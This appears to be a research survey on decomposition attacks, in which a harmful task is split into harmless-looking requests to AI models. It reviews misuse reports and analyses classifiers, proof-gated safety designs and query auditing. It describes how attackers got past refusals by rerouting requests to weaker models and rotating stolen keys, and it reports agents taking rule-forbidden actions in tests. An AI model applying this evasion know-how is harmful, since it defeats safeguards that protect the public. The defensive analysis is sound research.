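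Sometimes the parts of a task go to different companies' models. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes researchers on a state-backed grant who wanted to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily or evade immune defences. Claude blocked the most sensitive requests, and the platform they were using sent those to a rival model with weaker safeguards. Jones and colleagues tested similar pairs of models, but in this case nobody had to disguise the sensitive parts, because the second model's weaker safeguards let them through.

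The Las Vegas case of January 2025 is more ambiguous. A soldier died when the Tesla Cybertruck he had rented exploded outside the Trump hotel, and several other people had minor injuries. Police later said he had used ChatGPT while planning the explosion. He asked ordinary questions that a person could ask for many reasons, and together they served his plan, so the case outwardly resembles a decomposition attack. But it is unclear whether he split up his questions to get past a safeguard, since someone planning a project over several days will naturally ask about one thing at a time.

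### Why these reports cannot give a rate

These cases are a skewed sample because they include only misuse that was discovered. When someone splits a task well, the requests look harmless, so a provider is most likely to miss the cases in which splitting worked best. The Talos logs partly avoid this problem because their discovery did not depend on a provider noticing anything, but they have a different bias because they come from attackers careless enough to leave their logs exposed. Anthropic warns that the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them because they were notable and new.

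Each provider also sees only its own part of an operation. Anthropic investigated a political influence campaign in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI about activity on OpenAI's platform. Without such tips, a task divided between two companies could look harmless to both. Even within one service, a hacker who attacked European political parties mixed his requests with those of other users by running a month-long campaign entirely on their stolen access keys and rotating them.

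Outsiders cannot check most of these accounts, because the companies do not publish the full transcripts. Anthropic also has an interest in appearing vigilant, and Cisco sells security products. These are reasons for caution but not for dismissing the reports, particularly when a company admits that its own safeguards failed. The reports can also contain simple mistakes. The day after announcing the espionage campaign, Anthropic corrected its description of the attack's speed from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

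The reports also do not measure misuse uplift as Brown and colleagues define it. Anthropic's 2026 report uses "uplift" for the extra harm that an attacker causes with AI compared with having no AI. That comparison does not show what splitting added, or what the same attacker could have done with a freely downloadable model. The Talos logs show that this alternative is real. When a model refused to help one attacker probe other people's apps, he switched to a model without safeguards, which did the work.

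None of these reports contains the counts needed to estimate how often splitting succeeds in practice. A provider would have to count the users it refused to help with a harmful task, those who then asked for its pieces, and those who obtained all of them. It would also need to know how many honest users asked for the same pieces.

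## Why does a better check on each request not solve the problem?

No check on single requests can reliably stop splitting, mainly because honest users ask for the same pieces. A better classifier makes fewer mistakes about what a request asks for, but in a well-split task there may be no mistake to correct, because each request is harmless and the harm comes from what the sender does with the answers.

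### Two senders, one request

Suppose the exam student and a student revising for another course both ask the tutor to prove lemma B, in exactly the same words. A per-request safeguard receives only those words, so it must answer both students, refuse both, or, if it decides partly at random, give both the same chance of an answer. A larger classifier, a panel of mathematicians or a program that checks formal proofs could not tell the students apart either if the request were all they had.

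The argument assumes that honest people have reason to send the same requests as the attacker. Sun and colleagues checked this for 1,152 requests taken from split programming tasks. They had models write versions of each request with a harmless purpose, and kept a version only if the answer to it passed the same automated tests as the answer to the original. They kept at least ten versions for 848 of the requests. So most of these requests have plausible honest uses, though the experiment didn't measure how often people actually send them.

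### The smallest set of pieces to refuse

A rule that can't tell senders apart can stop a harmful combination only by refusing at least one of its pieces to everyone. A new example has four pieces, A to D, and three harmful combinations: {A, B}, {B, C} and {C, D}. Refusing one piece is not enough, because {A, B} and {C, D} have no piece in common. Refusing two is enough if the service picks A and C, B and C, or B and D. Refusing A and D would still let anyone collect B and C.

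The best choice of which requests to refuse depends on how often honest users make each one. If they ask for A 10 times a day, B 40 times, C 30 times and D 5 times, then refusing A and C blocks 40 honest requests a day. Refusing B and D would block 45, and refusing B and C would block 70.

Mathematicians call a set like {A, C} a hitting set because it contains at least one member of every harmful combination. The smallest hitting set is the least a service can refuse if it wants certainty, because somebody could collect any harmful combination that remains fully available.

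Sun and colleagues calculated what share of harmless requests a service would have to refuse to block 91 programming tasks. The tasks need 365 pieces between them, and the calculation used 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. It assumed that the service could always identify which piece a request was for. To block every task, the service would refuse all requests for the least-requested piece of each, including 17.54% of the harmless requests. Blocking only the quarter of tasks that require the fewest refusals would reduce this to 2.23%. These percentages don't predict the share a real service would refuse, because the number of harmless requests per piece depended on how many generated versions passed the tests. Real demand could be much more uneven. If most dangerous tasks include a piece that hardly anyone else wants, the service would refuse far fewer harmless requests.

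### Refusing at random

A service might prefer to refuse a small random share of requests, so that no piece disappears for everyone. Suppose a task needs six pieces and the service blocks each request for one of them with probability 1%, independently of the others. The attacker gets all six with probability 0.99⁶, or 94%. If he may ask for each piece twice, he misses a piece only when both requests fail, which has a probability of 0.01². He then gets all six 99.9% of the time. For n pieces, R tries at each and a blocking probability p, his chance is

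(1 − p^R)^n.

To bring that chance down to one half for six pieces, the service would have to block 11% of requests if he tries each piece once, 33% if he tries twice and 64% if he tries five times. Honest users can try again too, but about 11% of them would still have no answer after the same number of tries.

Random refusal is also inefficient. If honest users want the six pieces equally often, always refusing one particular piece blocks a sixth of their requests and stops the attack completely. Blocking a sixth of requests at random leaves the attacker a 33% chance of getting all six pieces with one try at each, and an 84% chance with two. This is because random refusal sometimes blocks several pieces of the same task, when one would have been enough, and none of another.

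The formula somewhat underestimates real classifiers, because their decisions aren't independent random events. A classifier that has refused a request will usually refuse it again if the wording is unchanged, so the attacker has to rephrase it, and a second try may help him less than the formula implies.

### What classifiers can tell apart

Brown and colleagues measured how well a classifier separates harmful pieces from harmless ones. They used Qwen2.5-7B to split their own biology and cybersecurity questions, which strong models refuse, and WMDP questions, which the same models answer. They counted pieces of the refused questions as harmful and pieces of the WMDP questions as harmless. Llama Guard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter classifier, then judged each piece by itself.

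They report the results as an AUC ("area under the curve"). A classifier gives each request a score, and the service blocks requests that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. The curve plots the share of harmful requests caught against the share of harmless requests flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means the classifier separates the two perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

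Llama Guard 3 reached 0.60 on the pieces and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts built from the same two sets of questions. Training it on a fifth of the attack's own data raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89, but a real defender would seldom have that data.

An AUC of 0.76 is less useful in practice than it sounds. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless requests catches only about 9% of harmful pieces. If one request in a thousand were a harmful piece, the service would raise more than a hundred false alarms for each correct one. A six-piece task gives the classifier six chances, so it would catch at least one piece 44% of the time if its errors were independent. But an attacker who could retry each refused piece once would get all six answered about 95% of the time.

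Some of the errors come from how the test was built. Each piece is labelled harmful or harmless according to the question it came from, but a basic fact about cell biology could be a piece of either kind of question, so no classifier could be expected to reach 1. The harmless pieces also came from questions related to weapons, which makes them harder to separate from the harmful ones than ordinary traffic would be.

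Sun and colleagues tested the two comparisons separately. Granite Guardian, a guard model from IBM, separated requests for pieces of a harmful task from ordinary traffic with an AUC of 0.72. Its AUC was initially 0.66 for attack requests against matched controls, but every control contained the same 162-character passage, which the attack requests lacked. Without that passage, the AUC fell to 0.50, which is chance level.

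The contrast is clearer with a much simpler classifier, based on words and short strings of characters, which scored 0.99 against ordinary traffic and 0.49 against the matched controls without the passage. It could recognise requests for the pieces almost perfectly, but this did not help it pick out the attacker's requests. The researchers designed the controls to ask for the same things as the attacker, so the result confirms the argument from identical requests only in a designed case. Real attackers may word their requests less carefully.

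### How much permitted answers can give away

In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues called defending against such attacks "in most cases futile", because any forbidden text can be broken into parts, and a useful model has to be allowed to produce the smallest of them. Even if a gate let through only two outputs, such as "yes" and "no", enough answers could spell out any text, since computers store text as ones and zeros. They concluded that a gate on outputs can guarantee safety only if it allows a single output.

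This extreme case requires weak checks on the questions and a model that works out the forbidden text and reports on it one bit per answer. At eight bits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 answers. The case shows that limiting outputs does not guarantee safety, but it is not a realistic threat. Ordinary splitting is more practical because the questions are harmless as well as the answers. Glukhov and colleagues did not study checks that consider the question and answer together, though they expected splitting to get past those as well.

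They did find an exception, which is a service that gives only answers from a fixed, approved list. Its provider could in principle inspect every combination of answers in advance. But a list of just 1,000 answers contains 166 million groups of three and more than a quadrillion groups of six.

The 2024 paper by Glukhov and colleagues replaces "futile" with a quantity. It starts from the belief-based score p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀) and defines expected leakage as the average of that score over the replies an attacker might receive, added up over all the forbidden answers. A safeguard meets the limit ε for k questions if expected leakage stays at or below ε for every attacker in a given class, whichever k questions he chooses. If a safeguard meets the limit ε for one question, the theorem gives this bound for k questions:

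leakage ≤ kε + D₂ + D₃ + … + Dₖ.

Each D measures how much a reply depends on the earlier replies once the correct answer is fixed. If the replies are independent in this sense, the D terms are zero and the bound is kε. If an attacker may ask ten times as many questions, the service must then allow only a tenth as much leakage per reply to keep the same bound. A stateless service can't count one person's questions, so it can't guarantee any limit on the total leakage.

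The class of attackers also matters a great deal, as a lock with a three-digit code shows. Someone who knows none of the digits gives the right code a probability of 1 in 1,000. Learning one digit raises this to 1 in 100, for a score of 0.01 × log 10, or about 0.02. Three such scores add up to about 0.07. But learning all three digits raises the probability to 1, for a score of log 1,000, or about 6.9, which is a hundred times as much. Adding the scores understates the total because the last digit is far more useful to someone who already has the other two. For that person it scores log 10, or about 2.3, and three times 2.3 is 6.9. The limit for a single reply therefore has to cover attackers who are missing only one piece. A safeguard with no record of earlier requests can't tell who they are, so it has to apply that limit to everyone.

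This caution makes the service less useful. Glukhov and colleagues describe a simple safeguard that gives the model's real answer with probability t and an uninformative one otherwise. If L is the most that one unfiltered reply could leak, setting t = ε / L keeps leakage within the limit ε (if L is already below ε, the service can always answer). In the lock example L is 2.3, so a limit of 0.1 means answering about 4% of requests. If refusals are worthless to honest users, the service is only about 4% as useful to them as before. Even then, someone who requests the same digit sixteen times has a better than even chance of getting it.

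A second theorem limits how useful any safeguard that meets ε can be. What an honest user learns from a reply is at most

ε + U + V.

U is the uncertainty an honest user would still have about his own question if he knew the answer to the forbidden one. V is how much the reply shifts an attacker's belief towards permitted answers. If the two questions are unrelated, U can be large and the limit hinders the honest user little, but if they are the same, U is zero. The limit therefore mainly hinders people whose work is close to the forbidden questions, such as vaccine researchers who need to know how a virus spreads.

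This theory would be hard to apply to a real service. The provider would need a list of forbidden questions and answers, a description of what attackers might already believe, and a value for L, which is a worst case over every possible prompt. The theory is also better suited to help that supplies facts than to help that does work for the user. The exam theorem follows from things the student already knows, so an ideal reasoner would learn nothing from a proof of lemma B. The tutor does work for her, which a measure of information largely misses. I would therefore use the theorems to explain why safety and usefulness conflict, not to calculate how much of either a service can have.

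### When it is worth refusing a piece to everyone

Better classifiers still help when pieces look suspicious on their own, as many seem to have done in the tests by Brown and colleagues. A stricter check also pushes the attacker towards more ordinary requests, which help less with the hard parts and leave more work for him or his own weak model. Refusing individual requests can also protect some single facts, because some questions can't be split. The method Glukhov and colleagues tested failed on some questions of this kind because the attacker's model could only repeat the original question.

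Refusing one essential piece to everyone can also be worthwhile. If no honest user wants the piece, the refusal affects no honest user. The 17.54% that Sun and colleagues calculated is a share only of the harmless requests for sensitive pieces. If such requests made up 1% of a service's harmless traffic, the refusals would affect less than 0.2% of that traffic. Refusing a piece is more worthwhile when several harmful tasks need it, as with B and C in the four-piece example. To prevent a task that could kill many people, a provider could reasonably refuse a much larger share of harmless requests.

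However, the piece has to be essential. If the attacker can replace it, find it in a library or get it from a model without safeguards, the refusal hurts honest users and barely slows him down. Lemma B is in many textbooks, so a tutor that refused to prove it would mostly inconvenience students who are revising.

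## What does a proof attached to each output leave unproved?

The strictest check proposed for an AI output is a mathematical proof that the output is safe. Unlike a classifier, which can mistake a harmful answer for a harmless one, a correct proof leaves no doubt about the property it proves. But if that property concerns only single outputs, a user can combine several outputs that each have it into something the designers wanted to prevent.

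### How a proof-gated design works

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that a powerful AI write a program together with a proof that the program meets certain requirements. A simple checker that the AI had no part in writing would then accept or reject the proof. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, so people could use the AI's work without understanding or trusting it. Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, has a proof checker of only 300 lines of code. Secure hardware would run such checks before any risky action, so that a drone would not fly and a DNA synthesiser would not start without a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that weaker guarantees are not enough, because if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable adversary may find it.

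*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such designs with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what the designers are unsure about. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not. Every output must pass the verifier's check before it can affect the world. For an AI that runs a power grid, the world model would describe how electricity flows, the specification would set a maximum load for each line, and the verifier would prove that a proposed switching order keeps every line below its maximum.

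Tegmark and Omohundro claim that their design can also "eliminate misuse", since no user can coax an AI into doing something harmful that it provably cannot do. This is true of harm the AI does itself, but in a decomposition attack the AI only supplies permitted pieces, and the user does the forbidden part.

### Where the work stands in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a programme set up to build this kind of system. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper" AI that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits for a given application, such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising clinical trials. The programme was also meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers.

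The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities he had planned to fund would probably arrive anyway. His successor, Ammann, adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers "has become less likely". The programme moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof, which it is applying first to cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027. ARIA is still developing methods that a gatekeeper would need, but its main effort is no longer getting the world to adopt one.

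Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, put a formal gate between an AI agent and its tools, such as the functions for issuing a refund or changing a booking. They wrote the rules in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs, and proved in advance that the gate's decisions always match the formal meaning of the rules, so the gate needs no new proof for each action. In customer-service tests with five models, agents without the gate carried out at least 33 actions that the rules forbade, and agents with it carried out none. When the gate's response named the broken rule, agents completed 70.9% of tasks, compared with 72.7% without a gate, a difference that could be due to chance.

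*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) sketches a system closer to the original idea, in which each action has its own certificate. The certificate proves that the required conditions held before the action and the required results held after it. The certificates form a chain, with each action starting from the state where the previous one ended. The first unsafe action breaks the chain, and the system blocks the agent.

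All of these gates depend on someone writing the right rules. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into such gates, warns that a gate with no judgement will execute faulty rules "exactly as written". Sankar and colleagues used a language model to draft their rules and corrected the drafts by hand, and they acknowledge that their proofs can't reveal a rule that everyone forgot.

### Correct proofs of too narrow a property

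Suppose the university gives its AI tutor a proof gate to protect the take-home exam. The specification can't forbid every answer that logically implies the exam theorem, because the theorem follows from the axioms of arithmetic alone and so every answer implies it. A usable rule would have to measure how much work an answer leaves for the student.

Suppose a full solution takes 40 lines: 12 to prove lemma A, 8 for B, 6 for C, and 14 for the argument that combines them. The university decides that the student must write at least 20 lines herself. Let w(S) be the number of lines left for someone who holds the set of answers S. The gate releases an answer x only with a proof that

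w({x}) ≥ 20.

The proofs show that A leaves the student 28 lines to write, B leaves 32 and C leaves 34, so all three pass. Any two together still leave at least 20. But w({A, B, C}) is 14, so a student who collects all three has less to write than the university wanted.

Every proof in this example is correct. The gate proved a statement about each answer, and the university needed a statement about all the answers together:

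w({x₁, x₂, …, xₙ}) ≥ 20.

The second statement does not follow from the first, however powerful the prover. (The example is also generous to the gate. To prove that 20 lines remain, it would have to rule out every shorter way of finishing the solution, including ways that use none of the three lemmas.)

A proof about each output can miss harms that arise only when several outputs add up or fit together. A limit on how much each answer helps with a harmful task does not limit how much the answers help together, just as a limit on each payment does not limit total spending. For some properties, though, a proof about each output is enough. If every answer contains only statements from the course textbook, then so does any collection of answers.

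Proponents could fairly object that the fault lies in the tutor's specification, not in the design. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications that cover more than a single output, including hyperproperties, which are properties of a whole set of possible runs of a system. They also require the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification. In their DNA screening example, however, an AI verifies "for a given sequence" that the risk of harmful use stays below a limit, with no mention of what the same customer ordered before. A broader specification would also require the gate to know which outputs belong together and what people already have.

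### When the gate can measure the effects of earlier actions

The gate can meet this requirement on a power grid. For example, a town might need 90 megawatts and have three power lines that can carry 50 megawatts each. An AI asks to switch off line 1 for repairs. The other two lines can carry 100 megawatts, so the gate proves that the order is safe and lets it through. An hour later, the AI asks to switch off line 2. This order would have been safe with all three lines running, but the gate measures the grid as it is now, finds that only one line would remain, and refuses.

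The gate doesn't need to remember the first order or know who gave it, because the grid's current state already reflects that order's effect. By induction, if the grid starts in a safe state and every approved order takes it from one safe state to another, it stays safe after any number of orders. An attacker therefore gains nothing by dividing a harmful plan among many orders, agents or accounts.

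The same reasoning applies to money. In an example from Sankar and colleagues, an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, so the gate would deny a request to spend another 70. Splitting the 70 into two payments of 35 would not help, because the first would bring the total to 95 and the gate would stop the second. Their gate also records an approved action before the tool carries it out, so a second request can't get through while the first is still in progress.

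In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) also rely on the measured state of a computer to reflect the effects of an agent's earlier actions. However, they think no formal guardrail can stop attacks that work purely through meaning and still leave the agent useful.

This protection works only if the measurements are accurate, every relevant action passes through the gate, and the measured state includes whatever would make a combination harmful. The last condition is the hardest to meet in a case like the simulated company in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. A gate could measure every change to the company's database and still miss a set of false invoices, because they can look just like real ones, and the difference may lie in whether anyone delivered the goods.

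### When the output is information

For the tutor, the relevant state is what each student knows and which students share their notes, and the gate can't measure either. It can log the answers it releases and prove statements about that log, but the log is an incomplete record of what students know. The student who asks only for lemma B may have found A in a textbook and got C from a friend. The gate also can't take back a lemma it released by mistake, whereas an operator can switch a power line back on.

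The gate built by Sankar and colleagues checks an agent's actions but not the text of its replies, and their tests show that this difference matters even when tasks are not split. In customer-service and travel tests, attacks that did their harm through text succeeded 30.2% of the time with the gate and 41.0% without it. In five categories of medical attack, including false diagnoses and ignored allergies, between 21.4% and 37.0% of direct attacks succeeded despite the gate.

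Many real systems produce both kinds of output. For example, an agent that manages a company's cloud servers changes settings that a gate can measure and writes explanations that an employee can copy into a notebook. A guarantee about the settings does not cover the explanations.

### Possible ways to close the gap

Proponents have several ways to respond, and each would have to establish something beyond the correctness of the proofs.

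One option is to confine the AI to a narrow task, as ARIA's original plan did. This works well if the task produces little that anyone could misuse. A list of switch positions for a power grid, for example, would hardly help someone build a weapon. The designers would have to show that no combination of the task's outputs helps with anything forbidden. A narrow subject isn't enough to show this, because the tutor teaches a single mathematics course and the exam covers that same course. Confining AIs to narrow tasks would also leave general-purpose models as they are, and attackers used those in most known cases of splitting.

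Designers could also limit the form of the outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that communicates only with a theorem prover and adds proved facts to a library. Their concern there is an AI that influences the world on its own initiative, and this design would give it few chances to do so. It would not stop the exam student, because a tutor that produced only machine-checked proofs would still give her A, B and C, and she could be certain that all three were correct. Even yes-or-no answers can spell out any text if there are enough of them, so a limit on form would also need a proof that the permitted outputs, however many there are, cannot together convey too much.

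Such limits can also block harmless tasks that need the actions they remove. In a second set of tests by Sankar and colleagues, the gate let agents read customers' records and public data but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The exception was telecoms, where harmless tasks rarely required changes. There the gate cut the attack success rate from 55.1% to 2.4% and left the completion of harmless tasks at about 75%.

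A more ambitious response is to include the recipient in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and highly accurate. They suggest instead describing a set of possible behaviours for each person and having the verifier prove that the output is safe for all of them. For the tutor, that set would have to include students who already have any two of A, B and C and lack only the third. The gate would therefore have to refuse all three lemmas to everyone, even though refusing one would be enough if students had no other source for it.

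A less strict specification could compare the result with what would have happened if the AI had not answered. Ammann's thesis includes specifications of this type, which limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. The gate could then release lemma B to a student who would otherwise have looked it up. But this would require knowing how likely she was to find it and what she already had.

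Probabilities also add up. Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask for lemma B will use it to finish the exam dishonestly. A gate that accepts a risk of one in 1,000 per answer would let B through every time, and after 50,000 answers the university could expect five dishonest solutions. Errors in the world model accumulate in a similar way. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a proved guarantee holds in reality with a probability of at least

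(1 − ε)^n.

If ε is one in 1,000, this minimum is about 37% after 1,000 steps and below 0.01% after 10,000. The true probability may be much higher, but the proof no longer shows this. People seeking to misuse the system also have an incentive to behave in ways the model predicts badly, so the designers would have to show that their estimates hold for people trying to defeat those estimates.

A gate could also restrict who may make requests. The hardware checks that Tegmark and Omohundro propose can include cryptographic signatures, so a service could require every request to be signed with an approved person's key. A valid signature proves that someone used the key, but not that the approved person sent the request (one attacker in Anthropic's 2026 report used stolen keys), will use the answer honestly or will keep it private. Restricting access to a small group of background-checked people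 can still greatly reduce the risk, but confidence in how they will behave comes from knowing them rather than from a proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro have a stronger answer for physical harm, which is to require proofs at several stages. In their example of a terrorist group that wants to release a virus, the AI that designs molecules, the chips that run it, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would all need proofs of safety. Even if the group collected its information in harmless-looking pieces, it would have to combine them to make something, and a machine at that point could check the whole result. This works only if the harm depends on such a machine, every machine of that type has the check, and the check can recognise a dangerous product, which is again a problem of measurement. The exam student can put her solution together without such a machine, and many kinds of fraud don't need one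 either.

### Can a specification describe harm through human use?

All of these responses except restricting access require someone to state formally what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard, giving the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. The designers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes. Even then, the rule would not prevent splitting, because a model can correctly believe that a proof of lemma B is harmless.

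Critics doubt that the necessary world models are possible. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to a complete set of formal rules. It adds that even with such rules, it would be very difficult to get data about the starting conditions that is accurate enough to prove strong guarantees. *Formal Verification is Overrated* says some of these proofs would need biological knowledge comparable to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". It supports using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

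Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a formal model at least makes explicit. The second point is fair, since a classifier can't measure what a student already knows either, and its designers may never state what they assume about her. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then accurate world models must be possible. This is a reasonable answer when the danger comes from the AI's own plans, but it is much weaker for split tasks, where the plan is the student's. The tutor can prove lemma B without being able to predict anything about the student who asked for it, and its skill at mathematics doesn't give the university a better model of her.

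So far, the objection to per-output proofs rests on argument rather than experiment. Brown, Glukhov, Liao and their colleagues tested splitting against trained refusals and classifiers. Sankar and colleagues tested a formal gate, but on customer requests and attempts to manipulate the agent, not on split tasks. The exam example is enough to show that safe outputs can form an unsafe collection, but it would take an experiment to find out how often this would happen with a carefully written specification.

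Success rates measured against refusals and classifiers are a poor guide to how often splitting would succeed against a formal gate, and could be too high or too low. A formal gate would release a suspicious-looking piece that a model would refuse, as long as the piece met the specification. But a gate that refuses everything it can't prove safe might block most of the pieces, along with much of what honest users want.

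## Can a gatekeeper prove something about the whole history of requests?

A gate can sometimes rule out harmful combinations of outputs if it keeps a record of everything it has released, but not if it checks each output alone. Database researchers have studied record-keeping gates since the 1970s to keep salaries and census returns private. The mathematics carries over to AI fairly well, but the gate needs certain information before the mathematics applies, and this is the main difficulty.

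### How two totals reveal a salary

Suppose a company lets its analysts ask for the total pay of any group of employees, but not for one person's pay. An analyst asks for the combined salary of Ann, Ben and Cat and gets 150,000, then for that of Ben and Cat and gets 95,000. Both requests follow the rule, but subtracting the second answer from the first shows that Ann earns 55,000.

A minimum group size doesn't solve the problem. *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) describes a database of nine political donors that answers only twelve questions. Each answer is the total given by three donors who share an attribute such as industry or region. But the twelve totals are simultaneous equations with only one solution, so anyone who asks for all of them can work out what each donor gave. Someone who already knows one donation may need only two totals to work out another. The sugar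 industry and north-east groups have two donors in common, so the difference between their totals is the difference between what the two remaining donors gave, and anyone who knows one of those amounts can calculate the other.

Dobkin and colleagues concluded that the decision to answer a question has to depend on the "query history" as well as the question itself. Their model has a set of facts the user must not know and a set she does know, including any she learned elsewhere. The database is compromised when the two sets overlap.

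They also proved that a simple quota can work. Suppose every question must cover exactly k people, and no two questions may have more than r people in common. Then someone who already knows m of the values needs at least

1 + (k − m − 1) / r

questions to learn a new one. With groups of ten that share at most one person, an analyst who knows nothing needs at least ten questions, so a limit of nine is safe. The limit is cautious, since the attack that Dobkin and colleagues constructed for this case takes 19 questions. If groups may share three people, the guaranteed minimum falls from ten to four. Outside knowledge lowers it too, though only from ten to nine for an analyst who already knows one salary.

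### Query auditing

Query auditing replaces the quota with an exact check. A program called an auditor keeps all earlier questions and answers, and refuses a new question if its answer, combined with the earlier ones, would reveal a secret.

For totals of ordinary numbers, the check is a matter of algebra. Write each question as a row with a 1 for each person it includes and a 0 for everyone else:

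- Ann, Ben and Cat: (1, 1, 1)
- Ben and Cat: (0, 1, 1)

Subtracting the second row from the first leaves (1, 0, 0), which stands for Ann alone. In general, the totals reveal somebody's exact salary if adding and subtracting multiples of the rows can produce a row with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A computer can check this quickly even for thousands of questions. In the example, the auditor would answer the first question and refuse the second. The auditor never gives an answer that would make its record unsafe, so the record stays safe after any number of questions.

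The check gets much harder when a secret can take only a few values. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a university lecture, gives an example with four secrets w, x, y and z, each of which is 0 or 1. They could record whether four patients have a certain illness. Three totals are known:

- x + y + w = 1
- y + z = 1
- x + z = 1

If the secrets could be any numbers, there would be many solutions, and the algebraic check would find nothing wrong, but there is only one solution when each secret must be 0 or 1. The last two equations make x and y equal. If both were 1, the first total would be at least 2, so both must be 0, which makes w and z 1.

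Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan (2000), in *Auditing Boolean Attributes*, proved that checking for such disclosures is coNP-complete. Every known method can therefore become impractically slow on some large cases, and most computer scientists doubt that a fast general method exists. They also found a faster, more cautious test. It passes a set of questions if every patient, ill or healthy, has a counterpart of the opposite status who appears in exactly the same questions. Swapping the two would leave every answer unchanged, so the answers can't show which of them is ill. The test refuses some harmless questions, because a set of questions can be safe without such pairs.

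### When a refusal reveals the secret

An auditor can also reveal a secret by refusing to answer. Suppose the secrets are three numbers a, b and c, and the auditor has already revealed that the largest is 9. The user now asks for the larger of a and b. If the answer is 9, it doesn't reveal any one number, so the auditor gives it. If the answer is below 9, it would reveal that c is 9, so the auditor refuses. The user can follow the same reasoning and infer from the refusal that c is 9.

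Refusals can reveal even more when combined with later answers. In an example that Shmatikov credits to Nissim, the secrets lie between 0 and 100, and nobody may learn any of them to within 1. The auditor refuses to give the sum of the first two. It would refuse only if both were very close to 0 or both very close to 100. It then answers that the second and third add up to 50. That answer looked harmless, but it means the second can't be close to 100, so the user learns that the first two are close to 0 and the third is close to 50.

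*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposes to fix this by having the auditor decide whether to refuse using only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, not the true answer to the new question. The user has the same information and could predict a refusal, so it reveals nothing about the data. In the example with a, b and c, an answer below 9 is possible and would expose c, so the auditor refuses whatever the true answer is. The drawback is that it also refuses when the answer is 9, which would have been harmless to give.

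The auditor for salary totals already works this way, because its check uses only the names in each question, not the amounts. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* instead works out everything each refusal reveals and accounts for it when auditing later questions.

### Colleagues who compare answers

Suppose one analyst asks for the total for Ann, Ben and Cat, and a colleague asks for the total for Ben and Cat. An auditor that keeps a separate history for each analyst will answer both requests, and the analysts can subtract the second total from the first to get Ann's figure.

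The auditor could protect Ann by treating all analysts as one person, but then one analyst's questions would limit what the others could ask. In a company with 100 employees, the auditor could never give more than 99 totals that don't follow from one another, because a hundredth would determine every salary. An analyst could also, on purpose or by accident, ask for a trivial total that rules out an important one. The company could reduce this risk by asking its most important questions first.

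Differential privacy, a later approach, avoids many of these refusals by adding random noise to the answers, but a mathematical proof with random errors in it is no use to a student.

### Access rules that depend on the past

Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989) sets out a related computer security rule for consultants and financial analysts, whose clients may compete with one another. An analyst who has not yet opened any files may choose any company. Once she opens one oil company's files, the system closes the files of every competing oil company to her, while a bank's files remain available. Her access depends on what she has already opened, so a colleague may still be able to read the competitors' files.

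Brewer and Nash also noticed that information could pass between competitors indirectly. Two analysts might share a bank as a client but advise competing oil companies. One could copy her oil company's figures into the bank's files, where the other could read them. A second rule therefore restricts what an analyst may write to one client's files while she has access to another's. The system can enforce this rule because the copying happens on the firm's own computers. It can't stop the analysts from talking, but the firm knows who they are and can dismiss them. A company that offers an AI model to anyone with an email address has much less control over what its users tell one another.

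Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, showed that a policy must meet two conditions if a monitor is to enforce it by watching a program step by step and stopping it before a forbidden step. First, whether a run of the program is acceptable must not depend on other possible runs. Second, an unacceptable run must go wrong at a definite step, after which nothing can put it right.

"Never send a message after reading the secret file" meets both conditions. "Answer every request eventually" does not, because at any point the answer could still come later. "Reveal nothing by refusing" also fails, because whether a refusal reveals anything depends on what the auditor would have done with different data, and a monitor that sees only one run can't observe that. Someone has to prove in advance that the auditor's design keeps refusals from revealing anything, which simulatable auditing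 makes possible.

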